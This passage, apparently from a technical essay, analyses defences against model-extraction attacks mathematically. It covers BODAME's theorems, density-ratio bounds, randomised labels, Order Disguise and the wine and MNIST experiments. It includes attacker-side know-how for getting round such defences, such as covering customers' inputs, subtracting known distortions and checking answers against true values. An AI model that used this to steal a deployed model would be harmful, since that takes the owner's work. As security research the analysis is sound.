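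The condition on the attacker's loss usually isn't a problem. Step 2 only needs the loss to be lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree, which is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, even though it isn't zero there. Step 2 fails with a ridge penalty, because the attacker then gives up some accuracy for a simpler function. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't directly cover the kernel attackers for whom BODAME has an exact solution. It also doesn't cover attackers with a limited number of queries, since the proof assumes the attacker minimizes its loss over the whole of $P$.

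### Copies that fit only approximately

For squared error, a short calculation replaces the perfect fit with an approximate one. Let $\alpha$ be the copy's average squared error against $g$ on the attacker's inputs. Suppose also that the density of $Q$ is nowhere more than $\kappa$ times that of $P$, so that no kind of input is more than $\kappa$ times as common among customers as among the queries. Then

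$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(g-h)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\tfrac{q}{p}\,(g-h)^2\right]\le\kappa\alpha ,$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities. The released model is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true one in root-mean-square error on $Q$, and the copy is within $\sqrt{\kappa\alpha}$ of the released model. By the triangle inequality,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-h)^2]}\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\kappa\alpha}.$$

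Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.0004$ and $\kappa = 25$. Then $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sqrt{\kappa\alpha} = 0.1$, so the copy's root-mean-square error is at most 0.2 and its squared error at most 0.04, four times the budget. The copy can reach this bound. Suppose customers ask only about one kind of flat, which makes up 4% of the attacker's queries, so that $\kappa = 1/0.04 = 25$. For those flats, the released model $g$ is 0.1 too high and the copy is 0.1 higher still, while elsewhere the copy matches $g$ exactly. The copy's squared error relative to $g$ on the attacker's queries is then $0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004$, and its squared error relative to the true values on customers' inputs is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

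An attacker can make up for a large $\kappa$ by fitting better. With $\alpha = 0.000004$, the bound on the root-mean-square error falls to 0.11. The number of queries this takes can be estimated from work on covariate shift, where a model trains on one distribution of inputs and faces another. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove an upper bound on the error of kernel ridge regression in this setting. If the answers carry no noise and the attacker's kernel can represent the released model, their bound scales as $\kappa/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of queries. Roughly 25 times as many queries therefore offset a $\kappa$ of 25.

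Ma and colleagues also study a weaker requirement than a finite $\kappa$, that the average of $(q/p)^2$ under $P$ is at most some number $V^2$. If the copy and the released model never differ by more than 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of $V\sqrt\alpha$ instead of $\kappa\alpha$. With $V^2 = 25$ and the same $\alpha$ of 0.0004, the bound is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Even an unbounded ratio does not necessarily stop the attacker. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), if the ratio grows polynomially and the inputs have suitable tails, the error on the new distribution is larger than the error on the old one by at most a factor polynomial in the logarithm of the sample size.

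The density ratio also explains a result from Mori and colleagues that the supports alone cannot explain. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines from 11 measurements. The attacker's 300 queries were the measurements of other wines with Gaussian noise added, and the team moved the mean of the noise progressively further from zero. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the attacker's support covered the customers' at every shift. The defence still worked well when the shift was large, because queries resembling real wines had become so improbable that 300 draws would be unlikely to include many.

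### An attacker who chooses its inputs

In the max-min problem, the attacker picks $P$ from a set $\mathcal P$. If that set contains $Q$, the attacker can pick $Q$ itself. Then $\kappa = 1$, and for an attacker whose family contains $g$ and who fits it exactly,

$$\max_g\min_{P\in\mathcal P}D(g,P)\le\max_g D(g,Q)\le\varepsilon .$$

So the most divergence the defender can guarantee is $\varepsilon$, and perhaps less, since another $P$ may suit the attacker better. With squared error and a fitting error of $\alpha$, the limit is $(\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt\alpha)^2$, and the attacker can lower $\alpha$ with more queries or better training. Moving second doesn't help the defender, because the budget still applies to $g$ on $Q$ even if the defender designs $g$ after the attacker commits to $Q$.

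The attacker doesn't know $Q$, but an approximation is enough for the density-ratio bound. Cheng and colleagues argue that attackers often have such an approximation, because large models now train on broad public data and attackers can collect similar data. A defender who can't tell attackers from customers by their inputs "must treat all queries equally". Cheng and colleagues' defence, MISLEADER, averages the answers of several networks with different architectures, in the hope that a single network will copy the average badly. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because MISLEADER works by keeping $\alpha$ high, but an attacker who trains a sufficiently flexible copy on enough queries can remove the advantage.

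There is also some evidence from language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested two detectors for unusual queries. Both detected an attack that generates its own question templates and follow-ups, but neither could reliably separate ordinary traffic from queries an attacker had drawn from a fixed pool. These results don't measure $\kappa$, but they suggest that getting close to $Q$ is not especially hard.

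### Answering at random

Theorem 1 assumes that the released model gives each input one definite answer. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, consider a defender who sometimes randomizes their answers. They score the customers' utility and the attacker's utility between 0 and 1. For a classifier that returns only labels, the customers' utility is the share of answers they receive that are right, and the attacker's utility is the share of customers' inputs on which the copy agrees with the true model. Each pairing of a defence with an attack is a point on a graph, with the customers' utility on the horizontal axis and the attacker's on the vertical. They call a set of such points an *adversary-benignity curve*. Points below the 45-degree line, where the customers' utility is higher than the attacker's, are good for the defender.

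In their main result, the attacker's expected utility equals the customers'. The attacker samples its queries from $Q$. The defender picks a region with probability $2\varepsilon$ under $Q$ and returns random labels there, which are right half the time, so customers' utility is $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose the family of models contains both the true model and a second model that gives the opposite label throughout the region and agrees with the true model elsewhere. Both disagree with the random labels equally often, so an attacker who minimises its error rate has no reason to prefer either. It ends up with either a perfect copy, whose utility is $1$, or a copy that is wrong on $2\varepsilon$ of inputs, whose utility is $1-2\varepsilon$. If it chooses between them with equal probability, its expected utility is $1-\varepsilon$, the same as the customers'.

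Random label flipping stops the attacker only if each label has an even chance of being flipped. Xian and colleagues also prove that if every label has a lower chance than that, the best-fitting copy is exactly the true model. If a defender flips 30% of labels at random, customers get a utility of 0.7, while an attacker with enough queries gets a utility of 1. The attacker needs only the majority label in each part of the input space, whereas a customer who asks one question has a 30% chance of getting the wrong label.

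Xian and colleagues compare their theory with published results for the boundary differentially private layer, a 2019 defence that randomises labels near the decision boundary. With 1,000 queries the customers' utility was around 0.90 and the attacker's around 0.62, and as the number of queries rose to 20,000 both moved towards 0.8. They take this as a good match to the 45-degree line. But the flipping probability near the boundary was 0.48, slightly below a half, so by their second result the copy should keep improving until it is exact, though this would take a long time. When the split is 52 to 48, an attacker needs about 2,400 independent answers for each small stretch of the boundary to be 97.5% sure of the majority there.

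Some points do fall below the line. In one of their simulations, customers had a utility of 0.98 and the attacker 0.90. The defender had distorted a linear classifier with a sine wave, and the attacker fitted a logistic regression, which cannot reproduce the wave. But when they used an algorithm to optimise the attacker's queries against a set of defences, on images of clothing and handwritten digits, almost all the points lay above the line.

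### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) ask how quickly a copy improves with the number of queries when the defender adds noise to numerical answers. The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published their framework in 2026 as *Model privacy*. They measure a defence by its *privacy level* after $n$ queries,

$$\mathrm{PL}_n=\inf_{\text{attacks}}\ \sup_{f\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f,h_n)\,],$$

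where $h_n$ is the copy, an attack is a way of choosing queries together with a way of learning from the answers, and $F$ is a class of possible true models. For each attack, take the true model in $F$ that it copies worst, and then take the attack for which that error is smallest. A high privacy level means that no single attack works well on every model in the class. One particular company's model may be much easier to copy.

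They compare defences with the same *utility loss*, which is the average squared error in a customer's answers and corresponds to $\varepsilon$. For most of the theory, they assume that customers and the attacker draw inputs from the same distribution on $[0,1]^d$, with a density that is nowhere close to zero. The following rates apply when the true model's answers change at a limited speed (a Lipschitz function) and the noise is not vanishingly small. They leave out constant factors.

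| Defence | Copy's squared error after $n$ queries | Attacker's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most $n^{-2/d}$ | nearest neighbours |
| Independent noise | $(\varepsilon/n)^{2/(d+2)}$ | any |
| Correlated noise | $(\varepsilon/n)^{2/(d+2)}+\varepsilon n^{-\gamma}$ | any |
| Same constant added to every answer | $\varepsilon$ | nearest neighbours |

A nearest-neighbours copy answers a question by averaging the recorded answers to the most similar queries. Independent errors largely cancel in that average, but correlated errors cancel more slowly because neighbouring answers tend to be wrong in the same direction. In the table, the correlation between two errors falls off as their distance in the sequence raised to the power $-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With one-dimensional inputs, eight times as many queries reduce the copy's error to a quarter under independent noise, but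 eventually only to about two thirds under correlated noise with $\gamma = 0.2$. Correlated noise helps the defender less as the inputs gain dimensions, since copying is then slow anyway. At $d = 10$, the error under independent noise falls as the number of queries raised to the power $-1/6$, and correlated noise with $\gamma = 0.2$ no longer changes that rate.

All of this is consistent with the limit in Theorem 1. Adding a constant is the extreme case of correlation. It is the same as releasing the fixed function $f + \sqrt\varepsilon$, so the attacker's copy also has an error of $\varepsilon$.

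### Answers that depend on the whole batch

One of Wang and colleagues' defences, *Order Disguise*, does exceed the limit. It works against an attacker who sends all its queries at once and fits a polynomial to the answers, using a statistical criterion to choose the degree. The defender picks a false degree $k$, at least as high as the true one, and adds to the answers the values of a polynomial of degree $k$. This polynomial has a large leading coefficient and is scaled so that its average square *on those queries* is $\varepsilon$. The altered answers lie exactly on a curve of degree $k$, so the attacker finds a perfect fit and accepts the wrong curve.

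A small example shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the true model answers 0 to every input, with $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $k = 1$. Inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density $3(1-x)^2$, so small inputs are common and inputs near 1 are rare. The attacker asks about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Order Disguise returns about −0.092, 0.112 and 0.315, whose average square is 0.04. These answers lie on a line with a slope of about 2, which reaches 1.74 at $x = 1$. Averaged over the customers' distribution, the copy's squared error is 0.20, five times the utility loss.

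Theorem 1 doesn't apply because there is no single released model. The defender computes a new curve for every batch, so the answer to a question depends on which other questions arrive with it. Each curve is accurate on its own batch, so every customer who sends a batch gets answers within the budget. But the curve that the attacker copies doesn't have to be accurate over all of $Q$, as step 4 of the proof requires.

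In a simulation with a quadratic true model, where the attacker's and customers' inputs had the same distribution, Order Disguise was the only one of five defences to make the copy's error larger than the customers' error. The main comparison used a utility loss of 0.25, at which the distortion was about as large as the signal, so customers also got poor answers.

The same idea doesn't always make the answers depend on the batch. For a hate-speech classifier, Wang and colleagues shifted every predicted probability towards the most common class in the batch, and the copy assigned most comments to one class. But if "normal" is the most common class in every batch, the shift is a fixed function, and a copy that fits it on shared inputs gives the same labels that customers receive, as in Theorem 1.

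How well Order Disguise works also depends on how the attacker learns. Wang and colleagues prove that against nearest-neighbours copies of Lipschitz models, no defence, even a batch-dependent one, can achieve a privacy level above the order of $\varepsilon$. Such a copy doesn't extrapolate from the answers it has seen, so a misleading slope does it little harm. An attacker who can choose both its inputs and its method can therefore again keep privacy within a constant factor of the limit.

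The attacker could also send its queries one at a time, waiting for each reply, instead of in a batch. The defender then has to fix every answer before seeing the later queries. The defender can still correlate the noise, but only in the order the queries arrive, and Wang and colleagues note that this may let the attacker learn faster. They leave the best attack and defence for sequential queries as an open problem. An attacker could also put the same query into two different batches and compare the replies. A customer who happened to do this would get inconsistent answers.

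## When the two sets of inputs do not meet

In Theorem 1, the copy's error stays within the fidelity budget because the attacker's inputs cover the customers'. BODAME's Theorem 2 is about the case where the two sets of inputs are separate. Mori and colleagues assume that inputs are single numbers, that customers' inputs fill an interval $[a,b]$, and that the attacker's queries fill an interval $[c,d]$ to its right, with $b \le c$. Under some further conditions, the defender can then make the copy's error as large as it wants without giving any customer a wrong answer.

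The main condition limits the slope of the true model and the copy. For some number $L$, each model's answers to any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $L|x-x'|$ (such functions are called $L$-Lipschitz). The released model can be any function. The attacker's loss is the same as in Theorem 1, and the budget and the divergence both use squared error. Both distributions have densities, so no single input has positive probability.

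When the attacker's and the customers' inputs do not overlap, the optimal value of the defender's problem is infinite. No single released model produces an infinite error, but for any finite target, some released model produces a larger error.

### Adding a constant

The defender answers truthfully everywhere except on $[c,d]$, where it adds a constant $C$ to every answer. Customers' inputs don't fall there (if $b = c$, the two sets of inputs share one point, which has probability zero), so this uses none of the budget.

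The attacker sees only $f + C$. Adding a constant doesn't change slopes, so as long as the attacker's family allows it, the family contains a perfect fit. Every best copy therefore equals $f + C$ on the whole of $[c,d]$. Now take a customer's input $x$. The attacker's nearest input is $c$. Between $c$ and $x$, the copy can fall by at most $L(c-x)$ and the true model can rise by at most the same amount, so

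$$h(x)-f(x)\ \ge\ [f(c)+C-L(c-x)]-[f(c)+L(c-x)]\ =\ C-2L(c-x).$$

Every customer's input is at most $c-a$ away from $c$. So once $C$ exceeds $2L(c-a)$, the mean squared error is at least $(C-2L(c-a))^2$, which grows without limit as $C$ increases. The same argument works in several dimensions if $c-x$ is replaced by the distance from $x$ to the attacker's nearest input.

The proof in BODAME has a slip at this last stage. It computes the copy's error on customers' inputs as an integral over $[c,d]$, where there are no customers, so the integral is zero whatever $C$ is. The two straight lines it uses to bound the error also run to the right of $b$, away from the customers. The theorem is still correct, but in the proof the integral should run over $[a,b]$ and the lines leftwards from $c$.

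For an example, let $f(x) = -x$, with customers' inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and the attacker's over $[2,3]$, and let $L = 1$ and $C = 10$. The attacker sees $10 - x$, so at $x = 2$ it records 8, where the true answer is −2. The copy that does best on customers' inputs falls as steeply as it can from there, which gives $h(x) = 6 + x$ on $[0,1]$. Its error is $6 + 2x$, and its mean squared error is

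$$\int_0^1(6+2x)^2\,dx=36+12+\tfrac43\approx 49.3 .$$

No copy that fits the recorded answers does better. A copy that continues the line $10 - x$ is wrong by 10 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 100.

Mori and colleagues conclude that the difference between the supports is crucial. They don't test the theorem's other premises, but simple calculations not in their paper show that those premises matter just as much.

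### Answers between 0 and 1

The range of the model's answers limits the constant $C$. A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $C$ is at most 1. At a distance $\delta$ from the attacker's nearest input, the guaranteed error is then at most $1 - 2L\delta$, a bound that reaches zero at $\delta = 1/(2L)$.

Suppose that $L = 0.1$, so that a probability can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Adding 1 to the attacker's answers guarantees an error of at least 0.6 at a distance of 2, but no longer guarantees any error at a distance of 5. For some true models, the guaranteed error extends further. If the true probability is 0 everywhere and the attacker is told 1, the copy must answer at least $1 - 0.1\delta$ at a distance of $\delta$, so it is wrong at every distance below 10.

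When the two sets of inputs are more than $1/L$ apart, false answers don't force a copy to make any errors on customers' inputs, whatever the true model is. The gap is wide enough for a copy's output to change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so some copy fits every false answer perfectly and is also right about every customer's input.

When answers are bounded, a wider gap between the two sets of inputs therefore forces less error. A wide gap can still help the defender by leaving the attacker with many copies tied for best.

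### How steep a copy can be

The proof requires a slope limit that no copy in the attacker's family can exceed. Without this limit, a copy can equal $f + C$ on the attacker's inputs and $f$ on the customers' inputs, however narrow the gap between the two sets.

Large neural networks have no useful limit of this kind. Self-attention, the part of a transformer that relates the words of a text to one another, can be arbitrarily steep for some inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified self-attention and constrained the weights throughout training so that they could prove a limit. A transformer with 145 million parameters whose slope they held below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained one. The version that matched the unconstrained model's accuracy had a proven limit of $10^{264}$.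 If answers lie between 0 and 1, a limit that high guarantees an error only within $5\times10^{-265}$ of an attacker's input.

However, proven limits greatly overstate how steep trained networks are. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared such limits with the steepest slopes they could find at actual data points. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the limit was about 40 orders of magnitude higher. They also trained a classifier with only two inputs, small enough to check thoroughly. Its steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points across the whole input range, while the proven limit was 389.

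So the attacker's copy is probably much less steep than the proven limits allow, and false answers may well affect its behaviour on nearby inputs from customers. Training tends to produce this result but does not guarantee it. The steepness also depends on how long the attacker trains. In one small network, Khromov and Singh found that the steepest measured slope grew 63-fold from the start to the end of training.

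### When the released model has a slope limit too

In Theorem 2, the released model can jump where the customers' inputs end. A company could arrange this by using one model for inputs that resemble its customers' and another for everything else. If it releases a single model with the same slope limit as the copy, the theorem's conclusion no longer follows, because the attacker's family of models contains the released model. The copy's error then need not exceed $\varepsilon$, and the result depends on which perfect fit the attacker's training finds.

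The true function is again $f(x) = -x$, and the released model is exact on $[0,1]$ with a slope of at most 1. From $x = 1$ onwards it follows $x - 2$, which raises the attacker's answers as far as the slope limit allows. On $[2,3]$ those answers rise from 0 to 1, while the true values fall from −2 to −3. Any copy that fits them has the value 0 at $x = 2$, but it can continue from there to the customers' inputs in many ways. Three such copies have the following mean squared errors, shown with those of the corresponding copies of an honest model.

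| Which perfect fit the attacker finds | Honest answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The one closest to the true model | 0 | 0 |
| The one that continues the straight line | 0 | 1.33 |
| The one furthest from the true model | 9.33 | 4 |

The top row uses the pessimistic convention, which breaks ties against the defender, and the bottom row uses the optimistic convention. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) mentions a compromise called partial cooperation, which uses a weighted average of the two values. With equal weights in this example, honest answers score 4.67 and false answers score 2.

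Distorting the answers in this way gains the defender nothing under the pessimistic convention. Under the other two it is worse than answering honestly, because an attacker who receives honest answers on $[2,3]$ can already be badly wrong on $[0,1]$. The false answers help the defender only if the attacker's training extrapolates in a predictable way, such as by continuing straight lines.

Stein and Zemkoho point out that a pessimistic problem may have no optimal solution, because the leader's value can jump as its choice changes. A cautious defender may therefore also have no best model to release, because a slightly better one always exists.

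A model with more parameters than training examples usually has many perfect fits, and training tends to find particular ones. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, show that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention describes the fit that common algorithms find. In one example, the leader replaces a large dataset with two artificial points, one per class, aiming for a flexible classifier trained on them to sort the original data correctly. Many boundaries separate the two points. The optimistic convention assumes that training finds one that also sorts the original data correctly, and the pessimistic convention assumes that it finds one that gets the original data wrong. Training from scratch instead finds the boundary with the smallest weights.

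Vicol and colleagues also found that training that continues from earlier weights tends to stay close to them. An attacker who starts from a public pre-trained network might therefore keep much of that network's behaviour wherever the queries don't force a change. If the network already handled customers' inputs well, false answers on other inputs might do little harm. The defender would have to know the attacker's starting point to predict this.

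### Models that cannot change course

Some models can't be exactly right in one region and wrong in another. A function is *analytic* if, near every input, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials are analytic, and so are Gaussian-kernel models and neural networks built from smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. Networks built from ReLU units, which have kinks, are not. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. So if $f$ and $g$ are both analytic and the budget is zero, $g$ must equal $f$, and the defender can't give a false answer anywhere.

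In Mori and colleagues' own experiment on wine quality, the true and released models both used a Gaussian kernel, so the released model could not have reproduced the construction in Theorem 2, and the defence depended on its budget of 0.1.

The obstacle disappears if the budget allows any error at all in customers' answers. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if we know an analytic function only to within some error on one region, its value at a point outside that region could be anything, even if the function is a polynomial. For example, suppose the correct answer is $-x$ and the model returns $g(x) = -x + s\,x^{10}$. The average squared error in customers' answers on $[0,1]$ is $s^2/21$, so a budget of 0.01 allows $s$ to be about 0.46. Customers' answers are then wrong by at most 0.46, but the attacker's answers are wrong by about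 469 at $x = 2$ and about 27,000 at $x = 3$.

Errors this large are only possible because nothing limits the size of the polynomial. Trefethen shows that such a limit restores some control, and gives an explicit formula for functions of a complex number. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ differ by at most 0.01 within a distance of 1 from the origin, and by at most 1 within a distance of 10. At a distance $r$ between 1 and 10, they can then differ by at most

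$$0.01^{\,1-\log r/\log 10},$$

which is 0.04 at a distance of 2 and 0.25 at a distance of 5. With bounded answers, an analytic released model therefore has little room for distortion close to its customers' inputs and more room further away. Those are also the distances at which a false answer forces less error.

The same mathematics applies to the attacker. If the copy is also analytic and its family contains $g$, then a copy that fits perfectly on $[c,d]$ equals $g$ everywhere. Its error on customers' inputs is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, even though the attacker never sent an input like theirs.

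But real attackers have a finite number of answers, often rounded, and a nearly perfect fit on $[c,d]$ does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere unless something limits how large the copy's values can be. Even with such a limit, accuracy can disappear quickly away from the data. Trefethen considers a function that is bounded on a long strip of half-width 1, with data only along the strip's short end. Getting three correct digits at a distance of $2\pi$ from that end requires data with about 45,000 correct digits. Very simple families, such as the straight lines of the rent example, avoid this problem.

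### An attacker who doubts the answers

So far the attacker has believed every answer the service returned. In the example with $C = 10$, answers that should lie between −3 and −2 come back as 7 to 8, and an attacker who knows roughly what to expect would notice. If the attacker discards every answer outside a plausible range of width $W$, the defender's false answers must fall within that range, so the guaranteed error extends no further than $W/(2L)$ from the attacker's inputs.

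If every answer is implausible, the attacker discards them all and has to guess. Guessing 0 for every customer gives a mean squared error of 1/3 in the example. The infinite value in Theorem 2 therefore overstates what the defender gains against a sceptical attacker. False answers can at most make that attacker's queries useless, which the defender could also do by refusing to answer them.

A single true answer can reveal the distortion. Suppose the attacker knows the true answer at some customer's input $x$ and has recorded $f(c) + C$ at its own nearest input $c$. If $C$ is greater than $2L(c-x)$, no function with slope limit $L$ passes through both points, so at least one of the answers is false. The proof of Theorem 2 guarantees an error at $x$ under the same condition. More generally, if false answers force every copy to be wrong at some input, a true answer at that input exposes them.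 The attacker might find such an answer in public records, or get it by asking the service an ordinary customer's question, which the service answers correctly.

The attacker may also be able to undo the distortion. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who know how a defence alters its answers, estimate the true answers from the altered ones, and train on the estimates. For squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the true answers that the defence would have turned into the one received. If the attacker knows that the defence adds 10, only one true answer is possible, and subtracting 10 recovers it. If the attacker knows that the defence adds a constant but not which one, a single true answer on $[2,3]$ is enough to work it out. In either case, the attacker still has to extrapolate from $[2,3]$ to $[0,1]$, but this is no harder than if the service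 had returned true answers.

Other attackers try to remove the distortion by averaging the model's answers to several modified versions of the same input, a method described in *Neural Honeytrace* (2025). But averaging doesn't remove a distortion that is the same in every answer.

The defender can prevent subtraction by returning 8 for every query on $[2,3]$. A copy that fits these answers must still equal 8 at $x = 2$, so its mean squared error on customers' inputs is still at least 49.3. But the service now returns the same answers whatever the true model is, so the attacker can learn nothing about the true model from them. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the attacker's expected squared error in recovering the true answers has a lower bound, which rises with the attacker's remaining uncertainty about those answers after seeing the altered ones.

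Even if the attacker can recover nothing from the service, a few true answers from elsewhere may be enough. In the example, if the attacker knows only that the true answer at $x = 0.5$ is −0.5 and gives that answer to every customer, its mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.08. With $k$ evenly spaced true answers and a slope limit of 1, it can keep the error to at most $1/(12k^2)$. This works much less well for images or text, because the number of true answers needed to have one close to every possible input grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

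## Partial overlap, and how a copy behaves outside its training inputs

Most attackers fall between the cases that the two theorems describe. Their queries cover some of the inputs that customers send, and the copy has to extrapolate to the rest. If the model's answers lie between 0 and 1, a short calculation, which Mori and colleagues don't give, provides an upper bound on the copy's error.

Suppose the copy gives exactly the released model's answers throughout the attacker's support, $S$. Let $u$ be the share of customers' inputs that fall outside $S$. The divergence then splits into two parts:

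$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-h)^2]=\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-g)^2\,\mathbf 1_{S}]+\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-h)^2\,\mathbf 1_{\text{outside }S}]\le\varepsilon+u .$$

Inside $S$ the copy equals $g$, so the fidelity budget limits the first part to $\varepsilon$. Outside $S$ the squared error can't exceed 1, so the second part is at most $u$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an attacker who covers 90% of customers' inputs gets a copy with an error of at most 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. At 50% coverage the limit is 0.51.

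The copy reaches this limit only if the defender spends the whole budget on covered inputs and the copy is as wrong as possible on every uncovered one, answering 0 where the truth is 1 or the reverse. The bound therefore caps the copy's error but doesn't guarantee the defender any minimum error. Without a defence the limit would be $u$, and the defence raises it by only $\varepsilon$. The defence can still raise the copy's actual error a lot, though. If a copy of the honest model would extrapolate perfectly, its error is 0, and false answers could raise it to as much as 0.11.

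$u$ does not measure how much each input is worth. If the uncovered tenth consists of the difficult cases that customers pay for, a copy that is nearly perfect on everything else may be of little use to a rival.

The bound also extends to copies that fit only approximately. Let $u_\kappa$ be the share of customers' inputs that are more than $\kappa$ times as common among customers as among the attacker's queries. With $\alpha$ again for the copy's average squared error against $g$ on the attacker's inputs, the density-ratio argument for full coverage gives

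$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-h)^2]\le\bigl(\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt{\kappa\alpha}\bigr)^2+u_\kappa .$$

With the same values as before ($\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.0004$ and $\kappa = 25$), the first term is 0.04, so an attacker with $u_{25} = 0.1$ has an error of at most 0.14. This version is more realistic, because it can count a region that the attacker reaches once in a million queries as uncovered.

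### A copy too simple to fit every answer

Both bounds assume that the copy fits the answers well. As with the flat delivery charge, a copy that can't fit them can be wrong even on inputs the attacker has asked about, and false answers on other inputs can make these errors much worse.

Suppose the true answer is always 0 and customers ask about $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ equally often. The attacker asks about 0, 1 and 3. The released model answers 0, 0 and 14, so no customer gets a wrong answer. The attacker fits a straight line to these answers by least squares and gets $5x - 2$. This line gives −2 at $x = 0$ and 3 at $x = 1$, so its mean squared error on customers' inputs is $(4 + 9)/2 = 6.5$. If the defender changes the 14 to 140, the error rises to 650.

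Here the attacker's inputs include every customer input. The false answer still makes the copy less accurate for customers because a line has only two numbers to adjust, so a least-squares fit that moves closer to the 14 moves away from the correct answers at 0 and 1. A quadratic has three numbers to adjust, and the curve $\tfrac73x(x-1)$ passes through all three points, so its error on customers' inputs is zero.

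An attacker who compared the line with the answers it had recorded would find errors of 2, 3 and 1, and could switch to a more flexible copy. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of answers, but an attacker who stops training early, or trains only the last few layers, may end up with a copy that behaves more like the line.

### The wine and digit experiments

Mori and colleagues tested their kernel algorithm on the white-wine data. The true model stored 350 wines. The defender used 1,000 more to estimate the divergence and 1,500 to enforce a budget of 0.1. Another 500 served as test data. The noise in the attacker's 300 queries had the same mean in all 11 measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. For each value of that mean, the team ran the experiment 50 times with reshuffled data and reported the median.

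As the shift grew, the copy of the released model became much less accurate. A copy of the true model stayed accurate even at large shifts, and rounding the answers to whole numbers gave almost the same result as no defence, so the loss of accuracy came from the released model's altered answers. The kernel, $\exp(-0.005\|x-x'\|^2)$, helps to explain why the copy of the true model extrapolated so well. Moving all 11 measurements by 0.5 still leaves a similarity of 0.986.

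As noted earlier, Gaussian noise covers every possible wine at every shift, so this isn't a test of disjoint supports. The coverage just becomes extremely thin. At a shift of 0.5, the noise density at a wine's own position is about $10^{15}$ times lower than at its peak. (The noisy version of some other wine may land closer.)

The true model also predicted poorly. In one run its mean squared error against the actual quality ratings was 1.377, while the ratings in this public dataset have a variance of about 0.78. Predicting the average rating for every wine would have given a lower error, so an attacker would have had little reason to copy the model.

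The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and small convolutional networks for all the models. Customers sent only 0s, 1s and 2s. The attacker sent either the same three digits, 1–3, or 7–9, and trained for 15 steps on batches of 64 images. An attacker who sent 1–3 never saw a 0, and 0s made up about 31% of the customers' test images. When the attacker sent 7–9, the copy of the released model was about 20 percentage points less accurate on customers' digits than the copy of the true model.

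However, the attacker had already trained its network on 12,600 labelled images of all ten digits, including many 0s, 1s and 2s, and adjusted only the final layers during the attack. The 20 points therefore measure how much brief training on altered answers damages an already trained classifier, compared with the same training on honest answers. They don't show that an attacker who knew nothing about the customers' digits would fail to learn them. The attacker could also have tested the copy on those labelled images, noticed the damage and gone back to the earlier version.

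Mori and colleagues found in two tests that a released model also misleads copies trained on fresh queries. For the wines, they kept the model computed for a shift of 0.5, whose error against the ratings was 1.477. They added fresh noise to the attacker's wines 50 times and trained a new copy each time. For the digits, they kept a released model with an accuracy of 98.47%, compared with 99.05% for the true model, and trained ten new copies on 768 queries each, again 7s, 8s and 9s. In both tests, the new copies performed almost the same as the original copy.

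These tests don't show what happens when the attacker reacts, because the new attackers drew from the same distribution and trained with the same settings. None of them changed the type of query, tried a different kind of model or checked the answers for signs of tampering.

### Support, density ratio and distance

The attacker's and the customers' input distributions can be compared in at least three ways, which can lead to different conclusions. One can compare their supports, their density ratio, or their Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one would have to move the attacker's probability to turn it into the customers'.

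A large Wasserstein distance between the attacker's queries and customers' inputs does not make the defender safe. Suppose customers' inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, 99% of the attacker's queries are at $x = 100$, and the other 1% have the same distribution as customers' inputs. The Wasserstein distance is 98.5, but the queries still cover the customers' whole range, and no customer input is more than 100 times as common among customers as among the queries. The attacker could make up for that difference by sending 100 times as many queries.

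Suppose the attacker asks only about 1,000 evenly spaced points in $[0,1]$. A customer's input has probability zero of being one of them, so the attacker covers nothing by the measure of support, and the density ratio is infinite. But the Wasserstein distance is 0.00025. If neither the released model nor the copy has a slope above $L$, the average absolute difference between them is larger on customers' inputs than on the attacker's by at most $2L$ times the Wasserstein distance. With $L = 10$, a copy that matches the released model at the attacker's points is nearly perfect on customers' inputs, with an average error of at most 0.005.

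A defender therefore can't rely on non-overlapping supports, even if it could establish that they don't overlap. In high dimensions, it usually can't establish this. A finite sample never shows that a region has zero probability. If 1% of the attacker's probability lies in some region, 300 queries will miss it about one time in twenty. There are also too many regions to check. If we divide each of the 11 wine measurements into a low half and a high half, we get 2,048 combinations, and 300 queries can reach at most 15% of them. Doing the same to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image gives about $10^{236}$ combinations.

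Support is also too easy to change. If an attacker adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one billionth to every query, the queries' support formally becomes the whole input space. This makes no practical difference, because the density ratio is still enormous almost everywhere.

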